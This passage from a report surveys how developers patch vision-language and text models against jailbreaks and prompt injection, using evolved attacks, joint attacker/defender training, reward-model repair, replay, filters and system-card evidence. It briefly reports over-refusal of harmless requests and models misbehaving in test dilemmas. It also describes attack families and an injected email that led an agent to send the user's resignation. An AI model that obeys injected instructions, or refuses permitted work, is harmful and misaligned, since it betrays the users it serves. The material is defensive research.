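Shi and colleagues first tested the attacker against an unchanged Qwen-VL-Plus. Over five generations of 60 inputs, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 38.6% to a peak between 62.7% and 78.6%, depending on which language model wrote the new inputs. When they evolved each family separately, the weaker families improved only slightly. Most of the attacker's progress seems to come from moving a good framing from one family to another, which suggests that a patch should also cover new combinations of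 known attacks.

### What three rounds achieved

In the full loop, CEMMA retrains the model after each generation. It rewrites the model's harmful outputs as refusals, pairs these refusals with the archived attacks, and fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a mixture that also contains VLGuard's safe examples. The paper says the mixture is 5% archived attacks and 90% benign data but doesn't account for the other 5%.

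The researchers ran three generations of 20 candidates on Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared the results with one-off fine-tuning on the original, unevolved dataset. The table shows attack success rates:

| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: one-off | Qwen: loop | LLaVA: before | LLaVA: one-off | LLaVA: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored images | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
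| FigStep | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Related pictures | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Related pictures, unseen benchmark | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard's harmful examples, unseen | 17.9% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 66.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |

One-off tuning was already enough for mirrored images and FigStep. The VLGuard row is more informative because neither version was trained on harmful examples from that dataset. The loop did better than one-off tuning there on both models, but for LLaVA most of the improvement came from one-off tuning, and about a third of the attacks still worked after the loop.

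The differences between the two methods are also uncertain. The paper doesn't give the sizes of its test sets, but its percentages are consistent with about 39 VLGuard examples. If so, Qwen's 13.2% and 5.1% would be 5 failures in 38 and 2 in 39, with 95% intervals of 6% to 27% and 1% to 17%. LLaVA's two figures would be 15 and 13 failures in 38.

The search is also very short, since three generations of 20 candidates can add at most 60 attacks to the archive. CEMMA never changes the images, so it won't find weaknesses that only a new image would expose. Shi and colleagues warn that in longer runs, repeated rewriting can make an attack drift from its original request. To limit this, they give older lines of attack fewer mutations.

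After CEMMA, Qwen refused none of VLGuard's safe examples, of which there were apparently about 40. This was an easy test because the benign training data also came from VLGuard, and models can learn to recognise that dataset's harmless requests by their wording. MOSSBench would have been a harder test.

The most useful missing test is another run of the attacker against the final model. The paper reports results only on fixed sets, so it doesn't show whether a fourth search would have found fewer attacks than the first.

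### Training an attacker and a defender together

Researchers have studied repeated patching more thoroughly in text models. Ge, Zhou and colleagues introduced an early example, MART, in 2023. According to Zheng and colleagues, MART alternates between using one model to generate prompts meant to elicit unsafe responses and training a target model on safe responses to those prompts.

Two projects from 2026 use reinforcement learning on both sides. Their method, GRPO, generates several responses to the same input, scores them, and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

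Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a harmful request. They then alternated, freezing one model while they trained the other. Half of the requests were harmless, and the defender lost reward for refusing them. These are attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, a fixed set of adversarial requests | 36.5% | 2.3% |
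| GCG, which adds computed text to a request | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR, which revises a request after each response | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns | 94.9% | 85.4% |

The last four rows show results against attackers that the defender had not trained against. The defender improved against all of them, but far less against the strongest two than on the fixed set.

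It is less clear that the attacker needs to keep learning. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its initial training, attacks from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak techniques, succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% when the attacker and defender were trained jointly. But the defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, compared with 94.5% after joint training. In this experiment, joint training mainly made the model more helpful.

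Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, ran a similar experiment at Microsoft with the same 7-billion-parameter defender and attackers of two sizes. Training against the smaller attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 85.9% to 31.7%, and training against the larger one reduced it to 21.2%. Wen and colleagues, using a different test setup, measured 70.1% for the same model before training. The defender trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, 88.8% compared with 95.6% for the one trained against the smaller attacker and 99.2% before training.

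The attacker also has to be good from the start. When the researchers began with an untrained attacker, average attack success on WildJailbreak was 32.1%, compared with 21.8% when they began with a trained one. They think the defender learns little when it beats a weak attacker too easily. But the results varied a lot between the three runs of each version, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

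The attacker gradually settled on a few ways of framing its requests, as Tava's attacker did. Two existing methods for keeping a model's output varied did not solve this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that it may be why the defender improved less on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks, where attack success fell only from 39.3% to 24.0% even with the larger attacker. They tested the defender on four fixed benchmarks, with no live attacker from outside the training, so the defender may be weaker than these figures suggest.

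### Choosing a new recipe each round

Zheng and colleagues vary the training method as well as the attacks. In each round of ReSI, three automated attackers search for failures in the current text model. The system then runs short training trials with different combinations of attacks and methods, and repeats the two most promising at full scale. If a candidate falls short, the system can add harmless counterparts to the attacks, mix in more general data, or continue with reinforcement learning.

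X-Teaming was not one of the three attackers. Its success rates fell on all four models:

| Model | Accepted rounds | Before | MAGIC | ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% | not tested | 43.4% |

This is the best evidence here that a loop can help against an unfamiliar live attacker. MAGIC matched ReSI on one model but had almost no effect on another, so a recipe that works on one model may fail on others. But Zheng and colleagues report X-Teaming results only for the final models, so their experiment doesn't separate the benefit of repeating the search from that of choosing a better recipe.

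They also tested H-CoT, an attack on a model's written reasoning, and its success rates fell from 72–100% to 0–18%. That result is weaker evidence because they sometimes used the same H-CoT requests to help choose which candidate to keep.

### Repairing the reward model as well

Developers who train with reinforcement learning often use a reward model to score responses. If the reward model gives high scores to some kinds of harmful answer, training will encourage them. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues (a different system from ARMS), searches simultaneously for failures in the reward model and in the model it is used to train.

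Their attacker writes a harmful request by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The researchers give the request to the language model and ask the reward model to score the answers. What they repair depends on which model fails:

| Failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| The language model responds safely, but the reward model scores the prepared harmful answer highly | Reward model |
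| The language model responds harmfully, and the reward model gives that response a low score | Language model |
| The language model responds harmfully, and the reward model gives that response a high score | Both |

They first repair the reward model by training it on pairs of safe and harmful answers, then use its corrected scores to train the language model. If they trained the language model first, it would learn from the faulty scores.

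The repair raised the share of safe responses from the language model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 75% to 95% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Repairing only the language model, using 3,000 of the attacks, raised it to 86%. Repairing both the language model and the reward model raised it to 91% with only 2,000 examples, so correcting the reward model seems worth the extra step.

Liang and colleagues then searched the repaired system again, and the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They did not attempt a second repair because they expected removing the last failures to make the model refuse too much, which is plausible but untested. Wrong refusals on XSTest had already risen from 7% to 10%, and reached 19% in a version trained without examples meant to prevent over-refusal. The attacks were all single text messages, so the 4.3% figure doesn't cover images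 or longer conversations.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward model, so a developer who patches only with written refusals can skip repairing the reward model at first. But if the developer later runs reinforcement learning with the old reward model, that model may reward the answers the patch removed.

### How later training undoes a patch

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to suit the current training data. If that data contains no old attacks, the model can stop refusing them without raising the loss. Researchers call this forgetting, and it can happen without any harmful data. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, training a text model to summarise conversations was enough to weaken its refusals.

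Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied a more severe case in a vision-language model. They took Gemma3-4B, which Google had already trained to be safe, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They tested it on 250 ordinary questions about unrelated pictures and 150 text-only prompts. For each question or prompt, a judge model scored three responses from 0 to 100 for misalignment, a broad measure of harmful or biased behaviour, and the researchers kept the worst score.

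The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on the picture questions and reached 41.2 on the text-only prompts. With a much smaller LoRA update, of rank 8 instead of 128, the scores were 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 with text alone, so a developer who tested the smaller update only on text would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The researchers also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. This matches the rank-8 result, including the margin of error, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The general trend is still believable, since the score rose with the share of harmful data.

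The scores may overstate the harm. The judge's instructions were to choose the higher score when in doubt, and it gave 95 to a response describing a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model getting worse at describing images.

The experiment also doesn't show what an ordinary product update would do, because the new data was harmful. It covers one small model and one round of fine-tuning, which eroded the model's original safety training, not a patch. It suggests that earlier safety training can erode if harmful examples get into a later training set, for instance when a judge wrongly marks them as safe.

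Gulati and Raval tried two remedies. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from another dataset lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. The second remedy, steering, takes the average difference in activations between the damaged model and the original and subtracts it from the damaged model's activations. The best setting lowered the score to 50.4, but steering with the same strength at a different layer left it at 69.1.

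Neither remedy came close to restoring the original model. A developer who finds such damage should probably return to the weights saved before the update, remove the harmful data and train again.

### Replaying old cases

The usual way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes old attacks and their safe responses into each new training set. The old attacks therefore stay in the adversarial loss, which rises if the model starts complying with them.

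CEMMA replays from its whole archive in every round. ReSI used smaller amounts in some rounds. In DeepSeek's third round, 1,680 of the 8,400 training examples (20%) came from earlier safety training. In Ministral's second round, the share was 44%. Attack success on HarmBench, which ReSI did not use for training, ended at 2.0% for DeepSeek and 3.0% for Ministral, far below where it began. But neither project tested a version without the old cases, so the results don't show how much replay is enough.

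A developer who replays only a sample of the archive should draw from every attack family. If the archive holds 900 email screenshots and 10 comic strips, a random sample of 91 will contain one comic strip on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none. The replayed data also has to include harmless counterparts, or each round may make the model refuse slightly more often.

### Regression tests before each release

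A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. For a patched vision-language model, the tests should include attacks from each family the developer has already patched against, along with harmless requests in the same formats. Some of the attacks must be ones the model never trained on. The developer should run these tests after every update, including updates unrelated to safety.

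ReSI accepts a candidate only if it is safer than the current model and its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions stay within three percentage points of the original model's. Comparing with the original model limits the total loss across rounds. If each round could instead lose three points relative to the previous one, five rounds could lose 15.

In one round on Qwen3.6-27B, the gate rejected a candidate whose instruction-following score had fallen from 98% to 92%. The system trained it further with reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 96%. H-CoT's success rate fell from 26% to 4%, and this version passed. The instruction-following test had only 50 prompts, so its three scores correspond to 49, 46 and 48 correct answers. A loss of two correct answers would have been enough for rejection, so chance could easily change the decision.

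A gate also misses any loss it doesn't measure. The final version of Ministral passed, but its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. For a vision-language model, the gate should at least cover reading text in images, describing pictures and returning coordinates, if the product uses them.

More tests bring more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of failing a model that is fine, at least one will fail 64% of the time. A sensible response to a single failure is to repeat that test with new examples before rejecting the model.

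Tests also become less reliable as developers reuse them. Part of each winning candidate's score is luck, and over many rounds of selection the model can become tuned to the test examples. Developers therefore need a separate set of attacks and harmless requests that they don't use to choose between candidates, and should replace some of it with newly found examples after each release.

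## How developers combine patches with other safeguards

Developers normally give a model broad safety training before they patch it, and after release they run it alongside filters and monitoring. A patch improves the model's own refusals, but developers still need monitoring to detect that a user has already tried forty versions of the same question, and filters to block a harmful answer once the model has written one.

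### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained Astra, a model that accepts images, on a large set of examples showing how the company's written rules apply to real situations. OpenAI also trained the model on attacks from automated attackers, including the agent that Wallace and colleagues built.

OpenAI then repeated known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new kinds. Running the attacked model for one part of the automated search took about 200,000 GPU-hours. Four outside red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. The company added mitigations. In its account, OpenAI doesn't specify whether these changed the model or the filters around it.

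OpenAI tests the model's resistance to jailbreaks with the production filters turned off, which is the right way to measure a change to the weights. On a fixed set of attacks, Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 5.8% and 59.0%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Astra's improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns is more encouraging, because OpenAI kept those attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on.

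On OpenAI's biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

### What the system cards report about images

The vision section of the Astra card is much shorter. OpenAI gave the model forbidden requests that combined text and images, and measured how often it responded safely. It generally scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a drop in the hate category wasn't statistically significant. The test included only requests the model should not fulfil, so a model that refused every request with an image would get a perfect score.

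The vision section doesn't describe any red-teaming with images or training on the results, and the descriptions of the jailbreak tests don't mention images. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V explained how red-team examples about people in photographs became training data.

Other developers' documents are similarly general. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes red-teaming as a way to improve the model's safety and inform decisions. The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the models' improvements, but describes safeguards by subject (cybersecurity and biology) rather than by type of input.

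In these passages, the developers don't report how many image attacks they found, how many they trained on, or how well the training worked on attack families left out of it. Most of the public evidence on image patches therefore comes from academic experiments on small open models. Commercial developers may have much better patches, or much better evidence about the patches' weaknesses, but they haven't published enough detail for outsiders to judge.

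### Filters around the model

An input filter checks a request before the model answers it. Developers can use an existing filter instead of building one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that takes text and images and returns scores for several categories of harm. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier with 4 billion parameters, and recommends it as an input filter for vision-language models.

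Some filters do jobs that patching a model is unsuited to. To find images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI compares uploads with known images by hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and looks for new ones with a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It has since documented its own image classifier for this material, and its *Deployment safety* page lists that classifier's model card separately from the cards for chat models. Even when a chat model correctly refuses to discuss such an image, the company still needs to detect and report the upload. The law also severely restricts who may handle these images, which makes them unsuitable as ordinary training data for a patch.

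Output filters check what the model has produced. For its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a separate model to check all text and image inputs, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. This gives the company a second chance to stop a harmful result if the first refusal fails.

Astra has a more elaborate system for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier looks for messages on these topics and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block a response. For some higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harm, the system pauses the text for a separate check on whether to continue. OpenAI trains these activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A patch also changes a model's activations, so developers should probably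 retest any activation classifiers after patching a model.

A filter adds the most protection when it fails on different inputs from the model. Suppose a patched model complies with 5% of a set of attacks and the filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of the attacks succeed. If the filter misses every attack that works on the model, 5% succeed and the filter adds no protection. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. A developer who trains both the patch and the filter on one batch of red-team attacks loses some of this benefit, since both will have the same gaps.

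Errors on harmless requests accumulate across safeguards. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of them and the filter independently blocks 3%, almost 5% are refused or blocked. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests the group thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

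### Different safeguards for different users

A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent and spread them over several conversations. Refusal training is poorly suited to this problem because each conversation may contain only one step. OpenAI also monitors accounts for patterns of behaviour and can restrict or ban an account.

Developers can also use account information to change how the model itself behaves. An ordinary patch gives everyone the same refusals, but OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on for accounts that seem risky.

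Some users also need fewer restrictions. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which security teams use to check whether a flaw is real. In a configuration for approved defenders, it completed 92%.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction by selling one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable is for general use, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted and is available to a small group of approved organisations. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch in June 2026, these safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic said they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

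Two months later, the company reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still blocked riskier areas such as virology and toxicology. Reversing a patch this selectively would be much harder, because the developer would have to retrain the model to answer most biology questions and then check that its other refusals still worked.

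Developers can also reuse a filter policy on a new model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users could look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 allowed this too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the company chose to keep blocking some harmless uses because the new model was more capable at cybersecurity. A patch changes only one model's weights, so the developer has to include the attacks and refusals in the training of each new model.

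### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) is the main source of the idea of fixing jailbreaks quickly after they appear instead of trying to prevent them all in advance. They assumed that a developer has seen only a few examples of a new attack and wants to block the whole family of related attacks.

The researchers first used a language model to write many variations on the observed attack, a step called proliferation. They then used the variations in five defences, none of which changed the chatbot's weights: fine-tuning an input classifier, showing the classifier examples in its prompt, comparing the embeddings of requests with those of known attacks, writing text patterns to match attacks, and adding a defensive instruction to the chatbot's prompt.

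Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks outside that distribution, such as altered versions of the known strategies. The results depended heavily on the quality of the model that wrote the variations.

*Rapid Response* starts by generating many variants of an observed attack, which would also be useful for a weight patch. In the invented case of the forged medical certificate, a developer with one photographed note could generate many more with different handwriting, paper and requests. But all the attacks in *Rapid Response* were text, and images are harder to vary without losing what made the attack work.

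Later work gives less reason to rely on a classifier alone. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences, including four separate filters and three changes to the prompt. A classifier that blocks known attacks and close variants can still fail against someone who keeps testing it. The developer will have to update the classifier again, so how quickly they can do that matters more than how well it first performs.

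Commercial developers now use rapid fixes. OpenAI asks outside testers for the full record of each attack so that its staff can reproduce and address the problem, and it has a response team for weaknesses discovered after release. Anthropic has used a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, to test how well its agents resist injected instructions.

### Patch, classifier or system prompt

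A developer who learns of a new attack can patch the model, update a classifier or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| | Weight patch | Separate classifier | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Days or weeks, mostly for testing | Hours or days; minutes to change a threshold | Minutes, plus testing |
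| Reversing it | Restore the old weights and lose any later training | Turn it off or change the threshold | Restore the old text |
| Side effects | Can change any of the model's behaviour | Blocks some harmless requests; adds cost and delay | Can affect every conversation that uses the prompt |
| With open weights | Stays in the model, but users can fine-tune it away | Users can leave it out | Users can leave it out |

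Training a patch is often quick. Zong and colleagues trained one for a small model in less than an hour. Testing takes longer because the developer has to rerun the old attacks and check abilities that seem unrelated to the patch. A classifier can't make the model worse at reading charts, so it needs a narrower set of tests.

System prompts are the fastest option, and developers use them for safety problems. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports dealing with weaknesses in self-harm and child safety largely by updating the system prompt of its chat website. But a prompt protects only the products that use it, so a company that reaches the same model through an API with its own system prompt doesn't get the fix.

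Prompts can also have surprising side effects, such as the refusals of harmless box requests that Shayegani and colleagues saw.

For a hosted product, it makes sense to use the faster safeguards first and patch the model later. If testers found that a flowchart could get past the model's refusals to help forge certificates, the developer could add an instruction to the system prompt that afternoon and update the image classifier within a few days. The developer would then include the flowcharts in the next round of fine-tuning. Once the patched model refuses them on its own, the developer can test whether the extra instruction is still worth its side effects.

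A developer who releases open weights can publish a recommended filter and system prompt, and responsible companies may use both, but a malicious user will run the model without them. Refusals trained into the weights are the only safeguard that comes with every copy. Removing them takes some work and a little knowledge, so a patch still helps against casual misuse. The developer can't update copies people have already downloaded, which is a good reason to do more patching before release.

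### Retraining agents on automatically found attacks

In two published cases, developers patched the weights of commercial models in response to attacks. Both cases concern prompt injection, where the user is the victim of hidden instructions, so the model is trained to ignore those instructions and finish the user's task rather than refuse.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attackers to write instructions meant to make Gemini reveal a user's private information while it was using tools such as email. The developers fine-tuned Gemini on these scenarios, with responses that carried out the user's original request. This made attacks succeed less often without significantly reducing Gemini's ordinary abilities. Some attacks still succeeded, and the researchers caution that no model is completely immune.

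The researchers also tested defences that did not change the model's weights, such as marking outside text as untrusted or having the model check its own actions. Some worked well against a fixed set of attacks but much less well once attackers adapted. The researchers recommend combining fine-tuning with other defences and testing every new version against adaptive attacks.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a faster cycle. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent. The model tried each attack in a simulator and could revise it based on how the agent reasoned and acted. In one example, the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation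 to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model. This process closely resembles the safety-patching cycle, but for a product already in use. The company compared prompt injection to online scams and didn't expect to solve it completely.

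Astra continues this line of training. In OpenAI's automated tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better in both tests, but Gray Swan's is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

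These cases are good evidence that retraining on discovered attacks can work in commercial models, but weaker evidence that it works against attacks hidden in images, since the main published examples hid the instructions in text.

### Targeted patches and broader training

A developer could also teach the model why it should refuse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared such approaches using older Claude models. Its main test placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it might misbehave.

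Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Other training generalised better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

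This is a serious argument against relying on patches alone, but the evidence comes from text models and concerns their own misconduct, not their answers to harmful requests. No one has shown that explaining the reasons for a refusal in text would make a vision-language model recognise a dangerous request in a photograph. Earlier experiments suggest it might not, since safety training on typed requests did little to make models refuse the same requests when they appeared as writing in pictures.

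A patch differs from broader training partly in scale. A patch built from a single picture format is narrow, whereas ARMS-Bench covers many strategies, and training on it reduced the success of other attackers too. Adding reasons, harmless counterparts and several output formats makes a patch more like general safety training.

Patches are still worthwhile even if broad training works better overall. Once someone posts a working attack online, anyone can copy it, including people who could never have found it themselves. Broad training might not stop that particular attack, but a patch almost certainly will, so leaving it unpatched would be hard to justify.

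Patching a model against known attacks also forces skilled attackers to spend more time looking for new ones, which makes other safeguards more effective. Suppose each attempt against an unpatched model succeeds 20% of the time, and the developer suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding before being suspended. If a patch lowers the success rate to 2% per attempt, that chance falls to 33%.
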